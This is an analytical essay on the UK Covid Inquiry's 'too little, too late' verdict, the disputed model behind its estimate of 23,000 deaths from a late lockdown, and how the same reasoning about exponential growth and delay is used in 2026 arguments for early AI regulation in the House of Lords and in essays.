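# The UK Covid Inquiry's "too little, too late" finding and the case for acting early on AI

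## What did the Covid Inquiry mean by "too little, too late"?

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry is an independent public inquiry into how the UK prepared for and responded to the Covid-19 pandemic, and how the pandemic affected the country. Boris Johnson set its terms of reference as prime minister, and it began work in June 2022 under Baroness Hallett, a former judge. Hallett divided the work into ten investigations called modules, each with its own hearings and report. In her first report, published in July 2024, she found that the UK had been ill prepared for any catastrophic emergency, let alone the Covid-19 pandemic.

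Hallett published her second report, on Module 2, on 20 November 2025. It covers the main political decisions of the UK government and the governments of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, from the emergence of the virus in January 2020 to the end of the last restrictions in May 2022. Her *Module 2 Report* statement, given the same day, summed up the response as "too little, too late", which some writers on AI have since cited as a reason to act before a danger is obvious. She first acknowledged that ministers worked under extreme pressure, initially without data, and that whatever they decided "there was often no right answer or good outcome". Her criticism is mostly about timing, which matters more in an epidemic than in most of politics.

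### Exponential growth and doubling time

A quantity grows exponentially when it multiplies by the same factor in each equal period. Its doubling time is how long it takes to double. If the doubling time is T, a starting number N becomes N × 2^(t/T) after time t.

Suppose that 1,000 people carry a virus and that infections double every three days. The first three days add 1,000 infections. After thirty days, or ten doublings, the total is 1,024,000, and the last three days have added 512,000. If a government waits a week to introduce a measure, it faces about five times as many infections, since 2^(7/3) is roughly 5. Real epidemics slow down as people become immune or keep apart, so this arithmetic fits only the early phase, when the numbers look smallest and governments have to decide whether to act.

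Infections are also detected late. If symptoms take five days to appear, infections in this example roughly triple before the people infected today start to feel ill, and more time passes before any of them are tested or go to hospital.

### January to 23 March 2020

Scientific advisers began meeting early. According to Hallett's full report, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (2025), Patrick Vallance, the Government Chief Scientific Adviser, called a first precautionary meeting of the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) on 22 January 2020. SAGE brings together experts from government, universities and industry to advise ministers, but does not make policy. It met again on 28 January, and Vallance took its conclusions to COBR, the committee through which the UK government first responds to emergencies. According to minutes released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024), COBR heard that the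 virus had killed 132 people in China, that it was passing from person to person, and that Germany had four confirmed cases. One infected person could infect two or three others.

Attendees at the same meeting heard that UK planning rested on the "reasonable worst case", the most severe version of an event that planners consider plausible enough to prepare for. For this virus, that meant up to 80% of the population being infected and a very significant loss of life. Hallett found that all four governments knew the figure.

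Hallett calls February 2020 "a lost month". By then scientists had realised that China had many more serious cases than it had officially reported, and that the virus had spread beyond China. She thinks the government should have moved faster at that point, but it did not. Neither COBR nor the Cabinet met during the February half-term holiday, and Johnson first chaired COBR on 2 March, as The Doctor, the British Medical Association's magazine, reported. Hallett attributed his slowness to "his optimism that it would amount to nothing" and to other government business. The devolved governments relied too heavily on the UK government to lead.

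The system for testing people and tracing their contacts also could not cope with a pandemic, and ministers did too little about it once this became clear. According to a book extract that the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2024) holds in evidence, officials had to decide where testing would do most good with a capacity of five cases a week. With so little testing and surveillance, the virus spread undetected and the threat looked smaller than it was. The Department of Health and Social Care made matters worse with assurances that the country was well prepared, which the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report 'In Brief' summary* calls misleading.

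The legal preparations show how much time the government thought it had. Before the COBR meeting of 2 March, officials advised against using the Civil Contingencies Act 2004, the general emergency law. They expected the peak in about eight weeks, which left enough time to pass a dedicated bill. They also warned that invoking the Act "might be seen as an overreaction or failure to prepare". COBR agreed that there was time to legislate, but the country was in lockdown three weeks later. Parliament rushed the Coronavirus Bill through in three sitting days, and it became law on 25 March. It contained no lockdown power specific to Covid, and ministers relied on a public health act from 1984 instead.

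By 13 March it was clear that true case numbers were several times higher than earlier estimates. The government had been trying to slow the spread, an approach that now risked overwhelming the health service. On 16 March the government advised people with symptoms to isolate, their households to stay at home with them, and everyone to avoid unnecessary contact. On 23 March it announced the first lockdown, a mandatory "stay at home" order.

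### The reasoning behind the verdict

Hallett says a fair judgment must take into account that the governments had to make their first decisions without data or a full understanding of the epidemic. She criticises them for what they did after scientists knew that China's official figures were too low and that the virus had spread abroad. By then, she says, "the warning signs were there", so she counts all of February as lost. Nobody yet knew how far the virus had spread in Britain, but there were good grounds for taking a very bad worst case seriously, and infections might be doubling while the governments waited for better data.

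Hallett is more tentative than some of the coverage about what earlier action would have achieved. She says that if the governments had brought in the measures of 16 March sooner, when fewer people carried the virus, the lockdown might have been shorter, and "conceivably" might not have been needed. The BBC's *Lockdown could have been avoided* dropped most of that hedge. Hallett is firmer that earlier measures would at least have left time to find out whether they worked. Only a week passed between the advice of 16 March and the order of 23 March. That was too short to tell, because the incubation period averages five days and there is a further delay before the sick reach hospital.

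She also found that, given the situation by mid-March, the lockdown should have come one week earlier. The Inquiry estimates that this could have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England's first wave. Its secretary, Connah, later conceded in *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson* that the executive summary had put this too definitely.

Hallett stresses that the Inquiry "does not advocate for national lockdowns, far from it". She says governments should avoid such restrictions if they possibly can, because they harm children's education, mental health, the economy and patients with other illnesses. She also rejects the criticism that the lockdown order of 23 March was wrong, because by then the advice was clear and the likely death toll unacceptable. The governments had no choice, but "it was through their own acts and omissions that they had no choice". On this account, a government that acts late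 loses more lives than one that acts early and also has to impose harsher restrictions.

Hallett found the same failure in autumn 2020, when the governments had much better data, more testing and ample warning of a second wave, and called it inexcusable. England relied on weak restrictions when a short "circuit breaker" lockdown in late September or early October might have shortened or prevented the lockdown of 5 November. The Welsh Government received advice on 5 October that it needed further restrictions but did not begin its two-week "firebreak" until 23 October. Ministers in Northern Ireland chose four weeks of restrictions despite advice that they needed six. Scotland quickly introduced strict local measures; its cases grew more gradually and it avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn. A comparison of four countries cannot isolate one cause, but the repeated failure is evidence that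 ignorance alone does not explain the late response in spring.

Hallett's lessons for a future pandemic include "the absolute requirement for quick and decisive action". When a threat may be growing exponentially, that means intervening earlier and harder than seems ideal, and treating a postponed decision as a decision not to intervene. A response that looks proportionate to today's confirmed cases is too weak because it doesn't account for infections that have yet to show up. In the example above, a minister who asks for another week of data accepts a fivefold increase in the problem if the growth is real, even though waiting feels neutral because nobody has to sign anything.

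### What could ministers have known?

The main dispute over the report is about what the scientists advised. Three people say that official scientific advice at the time pointed away from early restrictions: Dominic Cummings, Johnson's chief adviser in early 2020; James Phillips, a former science adviser in Downing Street; and Christopher Snowdon of the Institute of Economic Affairs, a free-market think tank. If they are right, the Inquiry blamed politicians for doing "too little, too late" when they were following their experts' advice.

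Much evidence supports them, including some of Hallett's own findings. The Week's *Five things we learned from the Covid Inquiry report* quotes her finding that Vallance was among those who "advised that restrictions should not be implemented until closer to the peak of infections". The worry was that the public would tire of rules that started too early and lasted too long. Hallett adds that the advisers "had not appreciated the likelihood of the NHS being overwhelmed before then". The BBC reported that Vallance told the Inquiry scientists had been "wrong" to think they could apply measures short of lockdown precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer.

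Records from the time support this. Minutes published by the UK Government show that on 28 January, SAGE's experts saw no evidence yet that control measures were affecting transmission, though they noted that it was too early to expect any. The minutes for 11 February show that they thought, with low confidence, that a British epidemic might peak two to three months after widespread transmission took hold. A minister who read those papers in February could reasonably have concluded that the hard decisions were still some way off.

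Other scientific opinion was less relaxed, at least in hindsight. The book extract in the Inquiry's evidence describes an adviser called "Chris", apparently Chris Whitty, the Chief Medical Officer for England, who spoke of the outbreak as a marathon and not a sprint. The extract tentatively attributes his caution to the backlash after an earlier scare, when the UK had stockpiled the antiviral drug Tamiflu at great expense. It also says that what was known by the end of January "should have set off the loudest of sirens".

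This rules out any suggestion that ministers spent February ignoring scientists who were urging restrictions, since Hallett dates the "clear and compelling advice" to mid-March. The finding about February is better supported, because much of it concerns preparation. Ministers could have expanded testing, planned how to enter and leave a lockdown, and convened COBR over half-term without being advised to close anything. SAGE had already asked its modelling group on 28 January what the UK could do to slow a domestic outbreak. And the 80% figure came from the official advice that the critics cite.

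Hallett seems too generous to SAGE. She describes its advice as high quality and says the government limited its usefulness by never setting clear objectives and by repeating that it was "following the science". Both criticisms of the government seem fair. But SAGE had not seen that hospitals would fill before the peak, and its advice to hold back until near the peak was a substantive mistake. It is not obvious that better objectives would have caught it. Ministers were also poorly placed to catch it. Many told the Inquiry that they lacked confidence with technical material, and Vallance wrote in his notes at the time that Johnson was "bamboozled" by the statistics.

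### The government's response

The government, by then led by Keir Starmer, responded on 25 March 2026. It "broadly agrees" with Hallett's 19 recommendations, two of which are only for Northern Ireland's institutions (UK Government, 2026). Much of the work it lists as done predates her report. It revised the guidance on publishing SAGE's papers in 2024. In April 2025 it updated the Amber Book, its crisis management guidance, with a default model of two Cabinet committees, one for strategy and one for operations, and principles for setting up a central taskforce. In September and October 2025 it ran Exercise Pegasus, its largest pandemic exercise so far. New guidance ensures that the chief scientific advisers of Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland are invited to SAGE from the start of an emergency. The government also published a new Pandemic Preparedness Strategy on the same day as its response.

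The government came closer to refusing some recommendations. It will not make children's rights impact assessments a legal requirement, arguing that they could become a mechanical exercise. Hallett also wanted a standard procedure, with time limits, for parliamentary scrutiny of emergency powers, but the government prefers to decide case by case.

Other commitments were not yet due. The government promised a public report on Exercise Pegasus in winter 2026, a 2026 update to how it selects experts for SAGE, and new terms for SAGE's participants by 2027. A review of the Civil Contingencies Act, the law that officials discouraged ministers from using in March 2020, is due to reach Parliament by March 2027. The prime minister also promised to arrange cover in case a future prime minister falls ill during an emergency.

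The lesson about timing has no such date. Hallett's recommendations cover advice, structures, communication, scrutiny and the protection of vulnerable people, and a government could carry out all of them and still act too late. The UK government formally responded only to the 19 recommendations and passed her other findings to policy teams "for consideration".

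## Would locking down a week earlier have saved 23,000 lives?

The claim is that England would have had about 23,000 fewer Covid deaths up to 1 July 2020, a 48% reduction, if lockdown had begun on 16 March instead of 23 March. The figure excludes Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland, and everything after 1 July.

The UK Covid-19 Inquiry sounded surer in some documents than in others. The main report uses "estimated" and "could have". Hallett said in her statement that the delay "may have cost lives" and that "the evidence suggests" a 48% reduction. The *In Brief* summary uses "modelling shows", and the executive summary says modelling "has established" what "would have been". News organisations dropped more of the qualifications. NDTV's headline attributed 23,000 excess deaths to the UK's delay, and the article mentioned England only in the text below. The headline of RTHK's *UK Covid inquiry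 says lockdown delay cost 23,000 lives* (2025) also omits England. The BBC's *UK did 'too little, too late', leading to thousands more Covid deaths* mentioned England but said flatly that the delay "led to" the deaths.

The Office for Statistics Regulation, which oversees official statistics in the UK, objected to the executive summary. In *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report*, its director general, Humpherson (2026), wrote that the wording overstated confidence in the 48% figure and could mislead the public. He stressed that he was not questioning Hallett's conclusions about timing. Connah replied the same day, conceding the point about the wording and promising stricter checks on the statistics in future summaries, but he stood by the finding.

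### Where the figure comes from

According to the two letters, Neil Ferguson, an epidemiologist at Imperial College London, gave the figure in evidence. It comes from a paper he wrote with Knock, Whittles and colleagues (2021), *Key epidemiological drivers and impact of interventions in the 2020 SARS-CoV-2 epidemic*.

Knock and colleagues extended a standard model, which divides the population into people who are susceptible, infected but not yet infectious, infectious, or recovered, and moves them between groups over time. They added age bands, care homes, hospital wards and intensive care, and ran the model separately for each of England's seven health service regions. They then looked for the settings that best reproduced the data up to 2 December 2020 on daily deaths, hospital admissions, bed occupancy, swab tests and antibodies in blood donors. One setting, the rate of transmission,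 could change over time, but only in straight lines between fixed dates, which the researchers chose to match changes in government policy.

Once the model roughly matched the record, they changed the date of the lockdown and ran it again. They estimated 48,600 deaths up to 1 July with the lockdown when it actually happened, 25,600 with a lockdown one week earlier, and 132,800 with one a week later. The first two numbers differ by exactly 23,000. (That is 47% of 48,600, not 48%, but nothing hangs on it.)

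The estimate of 25,600 deaths has a 95% credible interval of 15,900 to 38,400, so there is a 95% chance that the true number is in that range if the model's assumptions are right. Subtracting both ends from 48,600 gives a rough range of 10,000 to 33,000 fewer deaths, or 21% to 67%. Neither Hallett's statement nor the *In Brief* summary gives a range.

Humpherson found a bigger problem when he checked the simulation with Ferguson. The researchers had moved both the advisory measures and the lockdown a week earlier, to 9 March and 16 March respectively. The executive summary describes only an earlier lockdown. Connah correctly answered that the paper had not made this clear, but added that it "does not change the position". That is harder to accept, because the advisory measures also reduced transmission. In the model, an earlier lockdown without earlier advice would presumably have saved fewer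 than 23,000 people.

### Why half and not three quarters?

The simple arithmetic of doubling suggests a larger effect. If infections doubled every 3.5 days, for example, they would grow fourfold in a week. A government that stopped the growth a week sooner would have a quarter of the infections and, other things being equal, 75% fewer deaths. In a witness statement released by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), apparently Ferguson's, the doubling time in mid-March is 3.7 to 4.2 days, which would still mean 68% to 73% fewer deaths.

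A fall in deaths from 48,600 to 25,600 implies that infections grew only 1.9-fold over the week, doubling about every seven and a half days.

The obvious explanation is that people had already changed their behaviour. By 23 March many were working from home and isolating when ill, and schools, pubs and restaurants had closed on 20 March. An epidemic grows while R, the average number of people each infected person infects, is above 1, and shrinks once it is below. Knock and colleagues put R at 2.8 when the virus first arrived, and in their published results it had dropped below 1 in London before the lockdown began. If they had moved only the lockdown, they would have removed this week of slower growth, and growth of 1.9 times would look about right.

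But they moved the advisory measures too, so the week they removed was an earlier one, when few people had changed their habits and infections were still growing at close to their full rate. The fall should then be nearer 70%, so voluntary caution cannot be the whole explanation.

Care homes may account for much of the rest. They had 28% of the deaths in the first wave, and Knock and colleagues found that infections among residents kept rising after the lockdown, peaking on 31 March in London and as late as 20 April in the East of England. Once the virus was inside a home, it spread so easily that fewer visits from outside made little difference. If care home deaths had not fallen at all and all other deaths had fallen by 70%, the total would have fallen by half. Assuming no fall in care home deaths is extreme, and Knock and colleagues do not break down the 23,000 in this way, so care homes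 are only a plausible explanation.

### Would people have stayed at home anyway?

Tom Whipple, who writes on science for *The Times*, thinks nobody can know how many lives locking down a week earlier would have saved. Phillips, in *All I want for Christmas is a functional COVID inquiry #1*, quotes him complaining of "confident people with confident maths" who assume in their equations that people would have kept living normally "while thousands died in hospital car parks" unless a government stopped them. Modellers knew about this weakness long before Covid. Michael Simmons reports in *The Spectator* that when the Inquiry asked Ferguson about the assumption, he pointed to an essay he had published on the subject in 2007.

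Whipple's objection is a good one against many estimates of lives saved by lockdowns, but it only partly applies here. Knock and colleagues fitted their model to what actually happened, so their figure of 48,600 deaths already reflects everyone who stayed at home voluntarily. The objection is stronger against their figure of 132,800 deaths for a later lockdown, since frightened people would probably have cut their contacts further during the extra week. The estimate for an earlier lockdown assumes that an order on 16 March would have worked as well as the one on 23 March, which is doubtful. By 23 March the public had seen another week of alarming news, so people might have complied less readily a week earlier, in which case 23,000 is too high.

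Simon Wood, a statistician at the University of Edinburgh, has made the most detailed case against the model. In *Was R < 1 before the English lockdowns?*, Wood and Wit (2021) rebuilt an earlier version of the model and relaxed its assumptions. Knock and colleagues let the trend in transmission change only on 12 chosen dates, but Wood and Wit let it follow a flexible curve fitted to the data. With that change alone, the estimate of R was already around 1 on the eve of lockdown.

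They also lengthened two average delays that, they argue, Knock and colleagues had taken incorrectly from their own sources. The time from infection to symptoms rose from 4.6 days to 5.8, and the time from symptoms to hospital rose from 4 days to 6.5. Longer delays mean that people who fell seriously ill in late March and April caught the virus earlier than the original model implied. In the corrected model, R fell below 1 some days before the lockdown, so infections were already declining when it started.

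In a separate 2021 study, Wood worked backwards from daily hospital deaths to the likely dates of infection and got a similar result. An analysis of a randomised antibody survey, based on when people who had had the virus remembered falling ill, also estimated that R was below 1 four days before lockdown.

Wood and Wit conclude that the model gives "no sound basis" for saying how many people would have died under a different timetable. In March 2020 the government introduced several measures within days of each other, while public behaviour and the weather were also changing, and the model cannot separate these influences. If R was already below 1 when the lockdown began, the lockdown cannot have brought it there. Their results do show a further dip in R after the lockdown began, and they do not conclude that it had no effect.

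Knock and colleagues published their final version in July 2021, while Wood and Wit's paper was in review. Like Wood and Wit, they had shortened the gap between one infection and the next, but they kept the fixed dates and the disputed delays, and their main results barely changed. They note that other British studies also found that only national lockdowns consistently brought R below 1. Wood and other statisticians returned to the argument in *Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024), which included new analyses of several European countries. The Royal Statistical Society debated the paper in April 2025, and it drew more than 50 written comments.

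Wood and Wit seem to have the stronger case on when infections began to fall, because the antibody survey does not depend on either model. This weakens Hallett's finding less than it first appears, because if infections were already falling by 23 March, something earlier had brought them down, most plausibly the advisory measures together with the public's own caution. Giving the advice a week sooner would then have prevented a week of very fast growth, and might have saved a great many lives without any mandatory order. But a government can bring forward its own advice, not the public's alarm at the news from Italy, and nobody knows how much each contributed to the fall.

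Hallett's suggestion that earlier advice might conceivably have made the lockdown unnecessary is more consistent with Wood and Wit than with the model behind her 23,000 figure. In that model, advisory measures did not bring R below 1 in most of England, so infections would have kept rising, though more slowly.

### Complaints about the Inquiry's evidence

Other critics object more generally to how the Inquiry handled its evidence. Phillips cites Oliver Johnson, a mathematician at the University of Bristol, who says that some of the report's key sources contradict the claims it cites them for and that it draws mistaken inferences from modelling. Those would be serious faults, but Phillips does not link them to the 23,000 figure in his summary. He also quotes Lord Sumption, a former Supreme Court judge, who says that Hallett relied on "a remarkably limited range of material".

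Connah's reply to the regulator partly answers this objection. He says that Hallett used the model to illustrate a finding that rests on all the written and oral evidence, and that she accepted the consensus in that evidence for locking down a week earlier. But the reliability of that consensus depends on the choice of witnesses, which Sumption and Phillips are complaining about. The 23,000 figure, unlike the finding, also comes from a single model.

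UnHerd (2025) rejected the figure, citing a meta-analysis in which lockdowns reduced Covid deaths by just over 3% on average. An average across many countries is weak evidence about the effect of one week during rapid growth. UnHerd also cited a stronger challenge to Hallett, a study in the journal *Health Economics* that found no lower excess deaths in countries that acted earlier. It is hard in such comparisons to separate the effect of a government's speed from how far the virus had already spread, but they are a reason not to assume that acting earlier reduces deaths.

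The Inquiry also had defenders. *23,000 COVID deaths could have been avoided with earlier lockdown, inquiry finds* (Ireland, 2025) reports that the British Medical Association, a core participant in the Inquiry, endorsed the verdict. The BMJ published *Five fallacies harming learning from the UK's covid inquiry* (2025) a week later. In *Lockdown Redux*, Honigsbaum calls lockdowns a disaster but maintains that there was no alternative by March 2020. A commentary on allAfrica backs Hallett's point that earlier measures can be milder. None of these sources adds support for the 23,000 figure.

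### Prevented or postponed?

Some of the people an earlier lockdown would have saved in spring might have died the following winter. Knock and colleagues warn that locking down earlier could have led to a larger second wave unless the government had also brought forward its autumn restrictions. Fewer infections in spring would have left fewer people immune. The researchers estimate that R was 0.88 during the November lockdown and would have been 1.05 without immunity from the first wave, just high enough for infections to keep growing.

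An earlier lockdown would have removed only part of that immunity. Knock and colleagues estimate that about 1% of infected people died at the start of the first wave, so 23,000 fewer deaths means very roughly 2.3 million fewer infections, or 4% of England's population. Even that small share would have mattered in the autumn, when R was close to 1 and the effect of a slight increase in R could compound for weeks.

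Even so, people infected later were less likely to die. By the end of the first wave, the death rate among infected people had fallen to about 0.8%, as doctors learned to treat the disease and hospitals came under less strain. Vaccination began in December 2020, so people who avoided the virus until then had some chance of being vaccinated before they caught it. An earlier lockdown would probably have prevented many of the 23,000 deaths and only postponed others, but nobody has established the proportions. The BBC points out that the report does not suggest the UK's total of 227,000 deaths over the whole pandemic would have been lower.

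### How much to rely on the figure

The evidence that locking down earlier would have saved lives is much stronger than the evidence for how many. Knock and colleagues' whole range lies well below 48,600. Wood and Wit reject the calculation, but on their account earlier advice could still have saved many lives. Knock and colleagues' range is probably too narrow because, as Wood and Wit point out, it takes the model's structure and most of its assumed delays as given.

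The claim that delay is very harmful during fast growth is also well supported. Knock and colleagues estimated that ending the lockdown two weeks early would have added about 9,400 deaths by December, though they could not rule out that it would have added none. Starting it one week late would have added about 84,000 by July. Both numbers come from the disputed model, and the second is probably too high for the reason Whipple gives. But the gap between them is very large, because infections were rising each day in mid-March and falling by May.

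The exact figure of 23,000 deserves much less weight, because it is the middle of one model's range for one wave in one country, and the model assumed that the government also gave its advice a week sooner. The evidence suggests that acting a week earlier would have saved thousands of lives, and quite possibly tens of thousands, but it doesn't support a much more precise estimate.

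## How is the cost of delay in 2020 used to argue for early action on AI?

Few people, if any, have cited the Module 2 report, Hallett or the 23,000 figure in arguments about AI. The best-known comparisons between AI and early 2020 do not rely on the Inquiry, and one of them came out two months before its report. Their reasoning about growth and delay is partly the same as Hallett's, but her authority does not extend to their claims about AI.

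### The House of Lords

Within ten weeks of the report's publication, the House of Lords held two debates on superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Either would have been a natural place to cite the report, but Hansard (2026), the official record of Parliament, records no comparison with Covid in either. On 8 January, Lord Fairfax of Cameron asked how the government would keep advanced AI controllable. Pandemics came up only when Lord Goldsmith read out a statement by AI experts that ranks the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

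On 29 January Lord Hunt of Kings Heath asked for an international moratorium on superintelligence. According to Hansard, he cited the nuclear treaties of the 1980s and the Chemical Weapons Convention as precedents, and Lord Clement-Jones added the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

Two of the speakers in January had central roles in the pandemic response. Baroness Foster of Aghadrumsee, Northern Ireland's first minister in 2020, warned on 29 January against "scrambling with retroactive fixes after disastrous strikes". This is close to Hallett's criticism of governments like hers, but her example was social media. Baroness Harding of Winscombe, who ran NHS Test and Trace, used the Warnock committee on human embryology as her example. In 1984 it proposed a 14-day limit on experiments on embryos, when scientists could keep them alive for only about two days, and the rule has lasted 40 years.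 Warnock may be the better precedent for anyone who wants to regulate a technology before it arrives, because the committee did act early, whereas the Inquiry could only estimate what acting early would have achieved.

Several peers accepted the danger but rejected a moratorium. Baroness Neville-Jones thought one highly desirable but impossible while Donald Trump was US president. Lord Tarassenko called it unenforceable, and Lord Markham feared that a one-sided moratorium would let North Korea or al-Qaeda develop the technology first. These objections do not rule out other measures. Neville-Jones still wanted companies to report their work on AI, on the principle that "we should organise before we have to engage in expensive recovery".

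On 4 June Lord Holmes of Richmond asked whether the UK needed an AI bill covering all sectors. None of the peers who spoke before the minister compared AI with Covid, although some of their language resembles the Inquiry's. Holmes attacked the government's "wait-and-see" approach, according to the transcript on Westminster Brief, a website that republishes parliamentary proceedings. Lord McNally raised the idea of a committee like COBR to anticipate problems. The deputy chairman of the Telegraph Media Group warned that history would taunt Britain with the words "too late", but he was asking ministers to enforce competition and copyright law, so the phrase should not be read as an echo of Hallett.

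The next day, in a debate led by the Archbishop of Canterbury, one peer expected his colleagues to accuse him of crying wolf, and answered that there is a real wolf at the end of the story (Hansard, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

### Two essays that compare AI with early Covid

Julian Schrittwieser published *Failing to Understand the Exponential, Again* on his website in September 2025. He is a researcher at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and previously worked at Google DeepMind. He argues that commentators who see AI as a bubble, or think progress has stalled, are repeating the mistake of early 2020, when politicians and journalists treated a pandemic as a remote possibility long after the growth in cases had made it predictable.

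Much of Schrittwieser's evidence comes from METR, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do. METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long it takes a skilled human, that the model can complete with a 50% success rate. The time horizon on software tasks had been doubling about every seven months. Schrittwieser extended this trend and predicted that models would work on their own for an eight-hour day by the middle of 2026. He also predicted that at least one model would match human experts across many industries before the end of that year.

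His essay is about forecasting, and it does not say that AI is dangerous or ask governments to do anything. He uses the Covid comparison only to show how intelligent people can look at an exponential curve and see nothing much happening. He also works for a company that gains if investors and customers believe the curve will continue. That does not make his data wrong, but it is a reason to check it, which anyone can do because other people collected the data and it is public.

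Matt Shumer's *Something Big Is Happening* (2026) reached a far larger audience. Shumer runs a start-up that sells an AI writing assistant, and he invests in other AI companies. He asks readers to remember February 2020, a few weeks before the lockdowns, when a few people were worried about a virus overseas but most were living as normal. He thinks AI is now at the same stage, when warnings still seem overblown, and will bring a much bigger change than Covid did.

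His advice, though, is mostly for individuals. He tells readers to pay for the best models, spend an hour a day trying them on real work, build up savings and rethink what careers their children should prepare for. In 2020, the equivalent would have been closer to telling people to stock up on food than to telling the government to expand testing. Some of his advice would also bring customers to companies like his. The essay makes no case for regulation, so people who cite it as one are adding that conclusion themselves.

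### The policy argument

To get from these comparisons to a demand on governments takes several more steps. Assembled from the essays, the Lords debates and recent political writing, the argument runs roughly as follows:

1. AI's abilities are growing quickly and at a fairly steady rate.
2. The harm that people can see lags behind those abilities.
3. Protective measures take time to prepare, and they work less well when they come late.
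4. Waiting for certainty is itself a choice, with costs of its own.
5. So governments should act before the trend is obvious to everyone.

The claim about growth corresponds to the doubling of infections in early 2020. British ministers already accept something like it for AI. According to Westminster Brief, one told the Lords that the AI Security Institute, the government body that tests advanced models, had reported a sharp rise in capabilities over 18 months, with further growth "almost certain". Liz Kendall, a Labour MP who was technology secretary at the start of 2026, wrote in *Prepare or decline* (2026) that the task is urgent "because AI will never be weaker than it is now".

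Labour promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in July 2024, but there was still no bill on 4 June 2026, nearly 23 months later. If METR's seven-month doubling time holds, the length of task a model can manage grows more than ninefold in that time. A virus that doubles every three days grows as much in less than ten days. Governments therefore have far longer to react to AI than to such a virus, but they have also let far more time pass.

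A company can have a dangerous AI system before the public sees any effect of it, much as Britain had infections it was not detecting in early 2020. In the debate of 4 June, Tarassenko said that Anthropic had released its Claude Mythos Preview model only to a select group of partners, and that the AI Security Institute was the only government organisation outside the US to get access for safety testing. Another peer pointed out that the company had held the model back because of its dangerous capabilities, and that a more profit-driven developer might not. Someone who waited for a disaster before believing in those capabilities would be making the same error as a minister in February 2020 who waited for hospitals to fill. Epidemiologists could estimate the delay between infection and hospital admission in days, but nobody has a comparable figure for AI.

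The comparison between Covid and AI is closer on preparation time, since Britain ran short of both tests and time to try milder measures. Regulation is also slow. Lord Harper, who opposes a single AI regulator, still wanted a short law quickly, and warned against repeating the experience of the Online Safety Act, which took years to pass. Tarassenko wants Parliament to make the AI Security Institute an independent statutory body before 2028, because Anthropic predicts a better than even chance that AI will be improving itself by then.

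Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) is more pessimistic about timing, suggesting that rapid progress towards global AI governance may become politically feasible only in a crisis, when the harm from inaction is too great to ignore. If that is right, governments will probably act late whatever anyone argues, and the useful early work is to prepare agreements, powers and technical tools before the crisis comes. The parallel from the pandemic is Britain's failure to expand testing in February 2020.

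Hallett's verdict that the four governments had left themselves no alternative to a lockdown rests on the idea that waiting is a choice. Critics of UK policy on AI say much the same without mentioning her. Harding told the Lords on 4 June that "at the moment we are doing nothing, and that is really dangerous". The Oman Observer column *Warning lights on AI are blinking again* describes the usual sequence, in which institutions wait for an AI system to do serious damage, then hold hearings, appoint a commission and ask why nobody acted sooner. The columnist wants an early-warning mechanism that would gather weak signals before the damage is done.

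The conclusion, that governments should act early, matches Hallett's call for speed in a future pandemic. It does not follow from the other four steps alone, because it also depends on how bad the threat might be and how much harm a false alarm would do. Lord Leong, replying for the government on 8 January, said that without a shared scientific understanding "we risk underreacting to threats or overcorrecting against innovation". Ministers in January 2020 at least had one official worst case to plan for, while peers debating AI had no agreed figure. Fairfax cited an estimate by Anthropic's chief executive of a 10% to 25% chance that AI destroys humanity, and Lord Strasburger cited expert reviews that put the chance of an existential catastrophe at 5% to 20%.

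The argument also doesn't settle what "act" means. In the Lords alone, it covered a moratorium, a licensing system, a statutory testing institute, and a commission of philosophers and social scientists. In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a former defence secretary goes further than most and calls for a ban on superintelligence. He starts from nuclear war, which he long considered the greatest danger facing humanity.

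### What "early action" has meant in Britain in 2026

The UK government has mainly tested models, funded research and tried to strengthen its defences, and has put few binding limits on developers. By January the AI Security Institute had tested more than 30 models, and its alignment project was distributing up to £15 million for research into keeping advanced AI controllable. Companies submit to the institute's tests voluntarily, and the binding rules promised in 2024 did not appear in the King's Speech of May 2026. Baroness Lloyd of Effra told peers on 4 June, according to Hansard, that the government believes most AI systems "should be regulated at the point of use", by the regulator for each sector. The government had written to 19 regulators to ask how they would enable safe innovation with AI, and was planning a bill to let businesses try new products under controlled conditions.

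The government explicitly took a lesson from Covid only in how to organise itself. On 24 July Andy Burnham, who had replaced Starmer as prime minister, appointed Patrick Vallance to chair a new AI Taskforce. The Cabinet Office's *AI to power change at the heart of government* (2026) cited the Vaccines Taskforce of 2020 as a model of what an empowered unit clearly accountable to the prime minister could deliver. It described Vallance as best known for leading that taskforce, although Kate Bingham, a venture capitalist, chaired it in 2020. Vallance was also among the scientists who advised delaying restrictions until nearer the peak.

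So the government has drawn on the pandemic's best-known success, which was a fast delivery, and has not referred to Hallett's finding about delay. The taskforce's remit is to transform public services and promote growth. Vallance mentioned only opportunities in his statement on his appointment, but Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister who leads the taskforce and attends Cabinet, included securing the country among its purposes. Responsibility for the AI Security Institute also moved to the centre of government.

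Security became more prominent in the autumn. On 23 September the government made Jade Leung vice-chair of the institute and security adviser to the taskforce, as the Cabinet Office announced. Days later, after warnings of an extinction-level event, Narayan urged countries to "harden and build defenses" (Ahmed, 2026, *U.K.'s AI lead calls for countries to 'harden and build defenses'*). Hardening computer systems is like expanding testing capacity in February 2020, because both are useful even if the worst never happens and neither restricts anyone.

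Burnham gave his own warning on 30 November, saying that the development of AI could outpace human control and that the technology needed guardrails, according to ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026). He had just confirmed a cyberattack on the Department for Work and Pensions that probably used AI tools. He proposed a rapid review of cyber defences in every department and set out four principles: human control at every level, transparency, independent verification, and maximising benefits while reducing risks. Shehab Khan, political editor of the news site Zeteo UK, objected in *The UK Is Dangerously Unprepared For AI* (2026) that "principles are not laws" and that the government had still not committed itself to any. Burnham also proposed the review after an attack, so it is a poor example of acting before the harm is visible.

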